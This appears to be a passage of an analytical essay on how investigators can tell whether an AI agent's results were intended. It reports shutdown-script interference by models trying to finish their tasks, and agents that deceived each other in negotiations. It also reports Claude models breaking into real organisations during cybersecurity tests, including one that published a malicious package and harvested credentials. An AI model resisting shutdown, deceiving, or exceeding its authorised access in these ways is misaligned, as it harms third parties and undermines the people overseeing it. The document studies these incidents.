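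We also need to know the agent's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so it would count as 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. We can always get this score if we choose the preference after seeing the flips. Yudkowsky answers that we should suppose a mind with certain preferences only if doing so shortens our whole description of events, including the description of what the mind wants. Specifying the sequence it wants takes 30 bits, so we save nothing. We can also describe a coin that always lands heads more simply without supposing that it wants to.

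### The baseline and the list of outcomes

The score depends on how we count outcomes. If a vase can only be broken or whole, breaking it scores 1 bit for a robot that wants it broken. If we distinguish seven places where a whole vase might stand, there are eight outcomes, and breaking it scores 3 bits.

We can avoid this by weighting each outcome by its probability in some baseline situation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the baseline as what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Splitting one outcome into seven also splits its probability, so the score stays the same.

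But the score now depends on the baseline. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel to the right one of 64 flats. If the parcel would otherwise have been equally likely to reach any of them, the delivery scores 6 bits. If a porter would have delivered it correctly half the time, it scores only 1 bit. This sensibly allows for results that would have happened anyway, but the baseline can be hard to determine. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem.

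The same reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first could score vastly more bits of optimization power. Optimization power therefore does not measure how much effort or skill an agent needed.

The measure in bits also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a version that measures utility relative to the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring can change that score.

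### Luck, skill and a different aim

Three invented cases show how the two approaches differ: a lucky success, a skilled failure, and an agent whose real aim happens to be correlated with the event.

| Case | Scope and quotient | Optimization power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gambler bets on one roulette number and wins | Not enough evidence | 5.2 bits |
| A surgeon operates well, but the patient dies | Evidence of aiming at survival | 0 bits |
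| A car in a hurry hits a pedestrian | Evidence of aiming at the collision | 6 bits |

On a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, every single-number bet has the same chance of winning. The gambler's choice of number therefore makes no difference, so his scope of agency is zero and the quotient is undefined. If he can also refuse to bet, his quotient is 1, but his scope is still only 1/37, or about 0.03. A lucky win nevertheless scores 5.2 bits of optimization power. One win is weak evidence of anything, but ten in a row would score 52 bits and justify inspecting the wheel.

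Suppose the surgeon's patient had a 10% chance of surviving without the operation and a 90% chance with it, and no treatment could have put the chance outside that range. The scope for survival is 0.8 and the surgeon's quotient is 1. The patient's death doesn't change either figure, because both depend on what was likely when the surgeon operated. But his optimization power is zero, because death was the worst outcome and every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

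We can correct this by scoring the action instead of the result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines an action's optimization power as the average score of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. With a baseline of no operation, survival scores log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, so operating scores 0.9 × 3.3 = 3.0 bits even if the patient dies. The gambler's bet scores only 5.2 / 37 = 0.14 bits. Unlike the original score, this version requires a model of what each action would probably cause.

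Both measures give the wrong result for the car in a hurry, which is only trying to arrive sooner. Suppose the best policy for hitting the pedestrian has a 60% chance of doing so, the worst has none, and speeding to the end of the street has a 54% chance. The scope is 0.6 and the quotient is 0.9, so the method reports evidence of intentional behaviour. If we assume that the car wanted a collision, and only 1 in 64 ordinary trips ends in one, this collision also scores 6 bits.

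Adding scenarios with a drier road may not help, because speeding would still serve both aims. Investigators need scenarios in which the aims require different actions. Suppose the pedestrian will step out only after a fast car has passed. A car that aims to hit him should slow down, but one that aims to arrive quickly should not. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave the analysis of several conflicting intentions to future work.

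A false belief can have a similar effect. The thesis describes a car whose faulty vision system confuses speed signs for 30 and 80 km/h, so it drives at 80 where the limit is 30. Its quotient for speeding would be high in those areas, although it is only trying to drive as fast as the limit allows. The thesis argues that this result is acceptable because, for other road users, the fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. But the difference matters to the engineers repairing the car. If they replace the 30 sign with a 40 sign and the car slows to 40, they should repair its vision rather than change its goals.

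## Where an AI agent's ranking is to be found

In an invented example, we can stipulate that a robot loses 2 for breaking a vase. With a real robot, an investigator has to work out how it ranks its options, and the obvious evidence is what it does. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", a term that goes back to Paul Samuelson.

Using revealed preferences to identify accidents is circular, as it was with the smoker who thought she should quit. We would infer that whatever an agent does is its top choice, so the best-option test would count every action as intended. If a motor fault drove the robot into a wall, for example, we would conclude that it ranked hitting the wall first and that it crashed intentionally.

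### Breaking the circle

We can avoid this circular reasoning by comparing an action with the agent's other choices, as we did with the price of the smoker's cigarettes. If the robot takes the long path on 99 trips and the short path on one, the short trip conflicts with the ranking we infer from the other 99. This comparison works only if the ranking stayed the same across all 100 trips. If someone says that the robot preferred the short path just that once, their reasoning is circular again.

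We can also vary the options. Suppose the robot takes the long path when it could also take the short path or wait, but takes the short path once we remove the option to wait. No fixed ranking without ties fits both choices, so at least once the robot did not take its favourite option. We can also compare options in pairs. If an agent flips a coin for each of the three pairs among A, B and C, its choices will form a cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time. An agent that always follows a fixed ranking never produces a cycle.

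We can also look for evidence other than behaviour, such as a penalty for breaking vases in the robot's code. Without such evidence, even a complete and consistent record of choices isn't enough to establish the agent's ranking, because it doesn't show whether the agent is any good at getting what it wants.

### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function, R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer can see only the policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any preferences.

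If a robot takes the short path when it is clear and the long path when a vase is in the way, its behavior has at least three possible explanations.

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Fast deliveries and whole vases | It takes the best option |
| Slow deliveries and broken vases | It takes the worst option |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule |

All three predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so moving the vase or adding a third path won't help us choose between them.

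Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a robot wants broken vases and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that it wants whole vases and succeeds. For any policy, one of the simplest explanations is that the agent values doing exactly what it does, with a reward of 1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the same circular reasoning as revealed preference.

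The argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes one character. Second, it is a conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting how much detail an account of human biases would need. For a simple robot, the sensible explanation may be as short as the absurd ones, but it can't be much shorter, because a few extra lines of code would turn it into one of them.

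Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more lifelike case than a robot that always fails at what it wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Calling is her best option under either explanation. If Bob does hold the tens, she lost by bad luck if she wanted money, and intentionally if she wanted to flatter him.

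We could settle the matter by reading Alice's decision procedure. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Investigators can sometimes read a program this way, as long as a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually tracks the chance of winning.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

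People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A common assumption is that agents make mistakes at random, and make serious mistakes less often. In the earlier model of such an agent, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × EU). If we reverse the sign of both β and every utility, their product stays the same, and so does the predicted behaviour. We can rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that β is positive, which means the agent is at least trying to do well. But the model goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. If a robot always misjudges the same corner and hits the vase there, an observer who allows only for random mistakes will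 conclude that it wants to hit the vase.

We have some reason to assume that a trained agent is competent, because training selects for policies that earn reward and would eliminate one that reliably chose the worst option. The developers' reward function is therefore evidence of what the agent pursues. It isn't proof, because the agent may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training.

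We also need to know the agent's beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied language models that had to diagnose patients or defer. If we leave deferral aside, a model that gives illness a probability of p should say "ill" when

p × (cost of missing an illness) ≥ (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If the model diagnoses illness when p is 0.5, it treats a missed illness as at least as bad as a false alarm. If it diagnoses illness when p is 0.1, it treats a missed illness as at least nine times as bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for its probability in a separate conversation, then used its diagnoses to estimate how it weighs the two errors. This method assumes that the model acts on the probability it gives, though they report that changing how they asked for it made little difference.

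### Agents that keep a score for every action

Some reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, make the ranking easy to find. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a score, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The score estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now and its best-scoring action at every later step. After each step, it adjusts the score:

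new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best score in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, α controls how much one experience changes the score, and γ controls how much later rewards count.

Suppose the delivery robot's scores at the junction are 8.4 for the short path, 8 for the long path and 0 for waiting. An investigator can read the ranking directly from the robot's memory. The robot assigned these scores before it moved, so using them to judge whether the move was intentional is not circular.

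If the robot always took its best-scoring action, it might never discover that another score was wrong. Designers therefore often make such agents explore by acting at random on some steps. If our robot picks one of the three options at random 10% of the time, it takes the short path on 93.3% of trips and each of the other two options on 3.3%. When it explores the long path, the action is unintended under the best-option test. This is partly right, because nothing about the long path led the robot to take it. But the robot was working as designed, and an engineer who removed the random choices to fix the supposed fault would stop it learning.

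Exploration also causes about 1 in 28 of the robot's trips down the short path. These trips match its ranking by luck, as the faulty motor's did, but here a log of the random draws would identify them.

The scores combine what the agent wants with what it expects. The robot that loses 2 for a broken vase and puts the risk at 30% scores the short path at 8.4, and a robot that loses 20 and puts the risk at 3% would give it the same score. We can tell from the score that either robot took the path on purpose, but not whether it cared little about the vase or underestimated the danger.

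### Agents that have only probabilities

Developers can also train a policy directly, without any scores for actions. The agent then has only a probability of taking each action in each situation. These probabilities don't measure how desirable each action is, so if the delivery robot takes the short path 70% of the time and the long path 30%, it doesn't necessarily rank the short path first.

A football robot can aim its penalty kicks left more often than right without preferring left. Suppose it scores 90% of the time when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. When the goalkeeper guesses correctly, the robot scores 70% of the time on the left and 60% on the right. Against a goalkeeper who plays as well as possible, the robot should aim left 60% of the time and right 40%. Aiming either way then gives it a 78% chance of scoring, so it has no preference between them. It aims left more often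 only because, if it split its kicks evenly, the goalkeeper could cut its chance to 75% by always diving to the right.

The probabilities sometimes track desirability. Some training methods give the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, and the best policy under such a bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × score). An investigator can then recover the differences between scores from the probabilities. But we can't tell whether a 70% probability reflects a preference, a useful bluff or unfinished training unless we know how the developers trained the agent.

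### Whether intention requires a model of the world

Neither kind of agent needs to predict what its actions will cause, so researchers call both model-free. Ashton had earlier argued that we can ask what an agent intended only if it predicts results with a causal model of its own. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that model-free agents can also show a form of intentionality.

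Once training ends, a model-free agent chooses an action by looking it up in its policy. Ashton and Franklin compare this with what psychologists call System 1, or fast and effortless thinking, but warn that the distinction between System 1 and slower reasoning is disputed within psychology. They see no reason why a lookup should exclude intention, since people act intentionally out of habit. They use a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for X could stand in for the desire. If an action led to X in training, and the agent took it more often as a result, that history could stand in for the belief.

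They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. An agent that cannot predict what will follow from an action seems to lack something that the man at Anscombe's pump has. They answer that we can call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. An investigator who has the robot but not the simulator it was trained in may be unable to tell what a turn was for.

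Ashton and Franklin also suggest a test based on disappointment. Many agents have a value function, which estimates how much reward they will collect from now on. Suppose the delivery robot earns 3 for breaking the vase. As it sets off down the short path, it expects a total of 9.9 for the whole trip, including costs. If the vase survives, this estimate falls to 9. If the robot instead loses 2 for breaking the vase, its estimate starts at 8.4 and rises to 9 when the vase survives. The direction of the change shows which result the robot valued, but not what it acted *for*, because an agent can also be disappointed by things beyond its control. For example, the recommender system that earned more when users fell asleep would be "disappointed" whenever they stayed awake.

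### Language models and their next words

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it could produce next, it computes a number called a logit. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a program uses these to sample one token. A token with a high probability is a likely continuation, but not necessarily a desirable one.

Researchers get closer to a ranking by asking the model to choose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the gap between the logits of two answers as the basic evidence of a model's preferences. If a model must answer "A" or "B" and the logit for "A" is 2 higher, it will answer "A" about 88% of the time. Logits are easier to inspect than anything in a human head. But the logit for "A" may partly reflect the model's preference for the letter itself, as well as for the option it labels.

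### Evidence of a consistent ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They put each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, using this formula:

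P(the model picks x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much that utility fluctuates. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a variance of 1, the model should pick the better one 76% of the time.

The fit was better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of options formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The value larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which is evidence independent of the models' answers.

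These results show that the models' answers fit a ranking, but not that the ranking determines what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. A best-option test using these utilities would count nearly 40% of those answers as unintended, though nothing suggests that the models malfunctioned that often. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

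### Order and wording

When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which option had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. They averaged the answers across both orders of the options, so that always answering "A" counts as an even split. The utilities calculated from these averages predicted the models' other choices better.

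But averaging can hide a real preference. Suppose a model's preference for x adds 0.5 to the logit gap and its bias toward the letter "A" adds 3. It picks x 97% of the time when x is "A" and 8% when x is "B". The average is about 52%, but without the bias it would pick x 62% of the time. It is better to estimate the two effects separately, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Revealed Preferences*.

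Wording affects some comparisons more than others. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed similar when they changed the phrasing, the labels or the language, or placed the question within pages of computer code. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English moved eight models' average choice rates by about 20 percentage points, and reversed the favoured answer in two to six of the dilemmas for each model. Both findings can hold because a long ranking can stay much the same while several close comparisons flip. However, an investigator usually cares about a single comparison, which may be one of the close ones.

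Reversing a question can have a larger effect than rephrasing it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes 16 models that all leaned against using a tool when asked whether using it would be wise. Rephrasing the question in the same direction changed this leaning in at most one model. When the question was reversed, four models leaned toward using the tool under all three reversed wordings, and only seven still leaned against it under all three. The four that switched apparently favored a particular answer to the question rather than a choice about using the tool.

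### What models say and what they choose

Most of this evidence comes from asking models what they would prefer, but Wang and colleagues had each of 20 models carry out the task it chose. The models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work.

Many of the resulting preferences were strong. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question was typically large enough that it would choose the favourite 97% of the time. Models preferred abstract, reflective questions like those they wrote about when left to themselves. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, a preference that developers probably did not teach deliberately. More capable models were more consistent in their choices between questions. On professional tasks, this trend largely disappeared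 once Wang and colleagues left out the seven models that strongly favoured one position.

These preferences are called revealed because the choice has consequences for the model. Those consequences may not matter much to the model, since it is unclear whether a longer task leaves it any worse off. Still, the choices in this design are closer to those an agent faces at work.

How well a model's statements match its choices depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured how closely the ranking from the comparisons agreed with the ranking from the choices, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

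| How the models could answer | Agreement between the rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Forced choices throughout | Varied widely, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed when comparing values | Higher for most models, and about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed throughout | Near zero or negative for many models |

Agreement rose when models could decline to rank values they had no firm view on. It collapsed when they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, because many then declined so often that few choices remained to rank. A forced choice may therefore produce a ranking where the model has none. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the answers had no consequences.

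Yamin and colleagues found that the models they studied, including GPT-5, poorly described the trade-offs that best explained their own diagnoses. Trade-offs inferred from the models' choices predicted later decisions much better than their stated preferences did. An investigator who wants to know a model's ranking after an incident should therefore rely less on asking for it than on giving the model many similar choices, with the options in both orders, several wordings, and a way to decline.

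### Is an improbable output a slip?

Suppose a software agent has a 98% chance of asking permission and a 2% chance of deleting a file, and the sampling program draws the deletion. This is arguably a slip. The draw resembles a Q-learning agent's exploratory move. In the same situation, the agent would almost always ask, and nothing about the file explains why it did not ask this time.

Some models also react to unlikely words in their own replies as though something had gone wrong. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that models trained as assistants settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer. When the researchers inserted an opening on another topic, the models became less certain about what came next. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put an out-of-place word into Claude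 Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it tended to say it had meant the word if the researchers had first planted the idea of it in the model's internal activity. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on what it had been representing beforehand, although the researchers could fool it. In both studies the researchers inserted the unlikely words, so the results may not apply to words that a model samples itself.

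Almost every long output is improbable, so a low probability isn't enough to make an output a slip. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of about one in 1.4 billion, yet nobody would call it a slip. To find how probable an action is, we have to add up the probabilities of all the outputs that amount to that action. Even then, an improbable action need not rank low. An agent naming a file may have 50 equally good names, each with a 2% chance, and whichever it picks, it names the file on purpose.

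The 2% also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the program samples less likely tokens. If the agent chooses between asking and deleting with a single token, halving the temperature cuts the chance of deletion from 2% to 0.04%, and doubling it raises the chance to 12.5%. The operator chose that setting, and the sampling program worked correctly. Over enough runs, some deletions are nearly certain, just as breakages were over the delivery robot's 1,000 trips.

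The agent's next actions are often better evidence than the probability. A language model reads its own output as it writes, so it can react to what it has done. An agent that stops, reports a mistake and restores the file behaves like Ann apologising to the stranger she woke. If the agent instead deletes the backup too, the first deletion may still have been a slip, since a model tends to continue in line with what it has already written. But deleting the backup is a further choice, and a probable one if the agent nearly always makes it once the file is gone.

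## Tests on trained agents and the incidents of 2026

The formal definitions of intended results start from an agent's utilities, which investigators can rarely read from a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that needs only behaviour. Their first definition depends on what the agent would prefer if a result were going to happen anyway. To apply the second, investigators make the result happen anyway and see whether the agent changes what it does.

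### Fixing a result in advance

Suppose an agent's policy leads to a certain result. We fix that result so that it will happen whatever the agent does, and let the agent respond. If the agent now follows a different policy, it intended the result. As in the first definition, we may have to fix several results together, and we fix no more results or circumstances than it takes to change the agent's policy.

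Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two assumptions:

1. It is robustly optimal. Whatever we fix or change in its surroundings, it follows a policy with the highest possible expected utility.
2. It follows π rather than an alternative only if π is strictly better.

To prove this, first suppose that the agent switches to π′ when the result is fixed where π would have put it. Fixing the result there does not change what π is worth, so the first assumption implies that π′ is then worth at least as much as π, as the first definition requires. For the other direction, suppose that fixing the result makes some alternative at least as good as π. If the alternative is better, an optimal agent must switch to it. If the two are tied, we need the second assumption to conclude that the agent switches.

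Some agents break the second assumption by sticking to habits. The delivery robot that doesn't care about the vase takes the short path, worth 9, to save time. If we made both paths take 10 seconds, the long path would be worth 9 too. A robot that settles ties by repeating its last choice would stay on the short path, and we would wrongly conclude that it had not been trying to save time. We could avoid this mistake by making the long path slightly quicker than the short one. The proof also assumes that the agent's new policy was already in the reference set.

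Without the two assumptions, the behavioural definition covers almost anything that responds to its surroundings. A thermostat that turns on the heating in a cold room will leave it off if we guarantee that the room will be warm, so it counts as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition applies this widely, and say it is more appropriate for systems that we can better describe as maximising some utility.

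### Two agents that run towards a coin

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the definition to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In the standard version, the character starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right end. One agent trained only on standard levels, and another trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere. On a standard level, both agents run right and get the coin.

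The experimenters put the coin directly in front of each agent to guarantee that it would get the coin. The first agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. The second agent no longer went to the end, so it had intended to get the coin. The agents differed even though their developers had rewarded both for collecting coins.

The test leaves some questions about the first agent open. Ward and colleagues note that checking every combination of results would be infeasible, so they can say only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. The agent might also have been pursuing coins but failed to recognise one in an unfamiliar place, since it had never needed to look for them. To show that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, we would have to guarantee that result and see whether the agent did something else.

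### Conversations with GPT-4

In the same paper, Ward and colleagues try the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In the first example, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that its first answer was intended to get him medical attention.

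One pair of replies is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If GPT-4 recommended aspirin in 30% of its replies whether or not an ambulance was coming, there would be a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance that the first reply left it out and the second included it. Investigators should therefore ask each version of the question many times and compare the frequencies.

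Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana in the question, it agreed that this was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting at bananas. The apple question served as a control, showing that GPT-4's change in behaviour depended on which fruit the user named, not just on whether the user named one.

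In another version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended to get the user to say "monkey" as a means to "banana". But the user said "monkey" in response to GPT-4's hint, so nobody had fixed the result in advance. A program following a two-step script would also have moved on once the user said "monkey". A better test would have the user say "monkey" before GPT-4 says anything.

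### A translation that misleads the test

Ward and colleagues also report a case where their method seems to give the wrong answer. A user gives GPT-4 a French text containing instructions for making an explosive and asks for an English translation. GPT-4 translates it. When the user makes the same request but adds that he already knows how to make the explosive, which he names, GPT-4 refuses. GPT-4's behaviour changed when the user already had the knowledge, so the definition implies that it translated the text *in order to* teach him how to make the explosive.

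Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may have translated the French without recognizing what the instructions were for, until the user's remark alerted it. It would then be like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and would have taught the user unintentionally. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text both times, and the explicit mention of an explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have taught the user intentionally.

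Even on the second reading, teaching the user may not have been GPT-4's aim. It could have understood the instructions but translated them only because the user asked it to. His new knowledge would then be a foreseen side effect.

The problem is that the added sentence both guaranteed that the user had the knowledge and revealed the text's subject to GPT-4. We can separate these effects by testing two different sentences separately. The first names the explosive without stating what the user knows, and the second states that the user already knows everything in the text without naming its subject. If GPT-4 refuses after the first and translates after the second, naming the explosive caused the refusal.

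How the behaviour changed matters too. If GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user, learning that he already knew would have removed its reason to translate without giving it a reason to object. Instead, it apologised and refused, which looks much more like a reaction to danger than a loss of interest. The behavioural definition leaves out this evidence because it considers only whether the policy changed.

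The case also casts doubt on the argument for applying the theorem to GPT-4. Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 adapts well to many tasks, so it is arguably close to robustly optimal and the theorem approximately applies. But their proof covers only exact optimality. A nearly optimal agent can still switch between two options of almost equal value when nothing relevant has changed, and under a definition based on any change of policy, this switch counts as a sign of intent.

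### Persistence under failure

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay look for a different sign of intent. Courts often infer a person's purpose from how the person adapts to obstacles, and Gervais and Nay ask whether AI agents adapt in the same way. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system. Over 50 trials, the environment produced up to four kinds of failure, such as missing software and corrupted settings, in varying order and severity.

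The agent rarely repeated a command that had failed. It usually tried another method, and it never switched to a different goal, even in the trials where it gave up. Trials with all four kinds of failure had the highest completion rate. Gervais and Nay think this was because small fixes were hopeless there, so the agent changed its whole approach, for example by switching to another programming language. In some of the trials they counted as failures, the agent had written complete code, but the environment prevented it from running.

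Each failure removed one of the agent's options, much as the tester does in Gietelink Oldenziel's experiment. But nobody ranked the remaining options beforehand, so we can't tell whether the agent moved to its second choice or just to another option that might work. Finding no change of goal in 50 trials also doesn't rule out occasional changes. An agent that changed its goal in 6% of trials on average would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of never doing so in 50.

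The second experiment had two agents negotiate a software licence in 100 sessions. One aimed to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other aimed to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement, usually in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents also misled each other without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits and claiming costs that appeared nowhere in their objectives.

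A buyer agent that states a false budget limit may be trying to get a lower price, or it may be repeating a habit picked up from the many human negotiations in its training data. Gervais and Nay did not test which, but the behavioural definition suggests a test in which the seller agrees to the buyer's price at the outset, leaving only the other terms to settle. A buyer that invented the limit to lower the price should then stop mentioning it.

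Gervais and Nay say that their experiments were controlled, do not represent all AI systems, and do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They add that Claude Code, a programming agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human guidance. They present this as another example of autonomy, but it is also a reason to replicate the experiments independently, because an AI agent made the first judgements about whether other agents had kept to their goals. Their legal conclusion, which depends less on the details of the experiments, is that courts can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and hold the people or companies behind it responsible, without deciding whether it has a mind.

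### Staying on to finish the job

An agent that persists with a task can look sinister when this means resisting its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown script when told that their computer would switch off before they had finished a set of problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or had misread their instructions.

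They recreated the situation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning, which described the shutdown as an obstacle to completing the assigned problems. When they added an instruction making clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared.

This is strong evidence against a self-preservation drive that overrides instructions, but it doesn't make the original interference an accident. Like the robot that had to stay on to fetch coffee, the model apparently avoided shutdown on purpose, to finish its task. The result also doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on, which might still yield to a clear instruction. To check for one, we could guarantee that another system would solve the remaining problems after the shutdown. A model that cared only about getting them solved would then have no reason to interfere.

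### Real companies mistaken for part of an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes much more serious behaviour. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations, one of them in four runs.

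The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

In every run, the model broke into a system on purpose to find the flag. That act was also a break-in at a real company. Anscombe argued that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Whether each model intentionally broke into a real company depends on what it knew, and the three models came to different conclusions.

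| Model | What it came to believe | What it did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The target was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model, in one run | The target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise | Stopped |

At first, all three had some reason to think their targets were simulated. Their instructions said so, and Anthropic notes that such exercises often include realistic details. Until they had evidence that the targets were real, attacking a real company was an accident caused by a false belief.

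This excuse did not apply to Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that it was dealing with a real system. It still had no evident interest in harming a real company, since it would presumably have attacked a simulated one in the same way. The harm was therefore a side effect by the guarantee test, although the model knew about it.

Opus 4.7 may also have thought that it had permission. Anthropic reports that in two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Later in the disclosure, Anthropic gives this explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued. The explanation may be right, but the account of this incident supports it for only two of the runs. In the other two, the model may have known that the company had not given permission, or may not have considered the question.

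Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry. It wrote early on that if this were the real internet, doing so would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. It created the accounts it needed and tried to obtain money for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

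One of those systems belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had never heard of. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to gain further access, apparently mistaking the company's automated scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. Given its beliefs, it did not knowingly attack a real business, but it had recognised the risk and dismissed it on poor grounds, so its conduct was closer to recklessness than to an innocent mistake. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised that the package was going onto a real registry, and that the model's conduct was less than ideal whatever it believed.

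It matters whether Mythos 5 weighed the evidence badly or reached its conclusion because that conclusion let it continue. To find out, investigators could show the model the same evidence in a separate conversation, with no flag to capture, and ask how likely the internet connection is to be real. If the model is confident there that the connection is real, its goal probably influenced its belief during the exercise.

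The internal research model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real. Once it reached that conclusion, it stopped without being told to, which is good evidence that it would not knowingly have attacked a real company. This does not show that the newer model was generally safer than Opus 4.7, because the two models faced different targets and saw different evidence. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

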